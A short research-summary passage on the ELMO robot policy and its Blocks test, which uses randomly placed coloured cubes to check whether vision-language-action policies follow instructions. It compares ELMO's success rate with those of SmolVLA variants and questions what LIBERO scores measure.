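A policy can score well on LIBERO without understanding the instruction, because the layout of the scene often reveals the task. *ELMO* introduces the Blocks test to prevent this, with five coloured cubes placed at random so that only the instruction determines which one the robot should move. SmolVLA succeeded in 4.9% of trials with continuous actions, 3.2% with FAST and 4.7% with EDAR. The ELMO policy, which learns its action codes together with the planner and keeps using camera images while carrying them out, succeeded in 38.6%.

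The task also requires precision, since the gripper opens only 7 millimetres wider than a cube. But the three SmolVLA versions failed almost equally often, even though their LIBERO scores differ by up to five points. A tokenizer's lead on LIBERO may therefore reflect how well the policy performs familiar movements more than how well it chooses between them.
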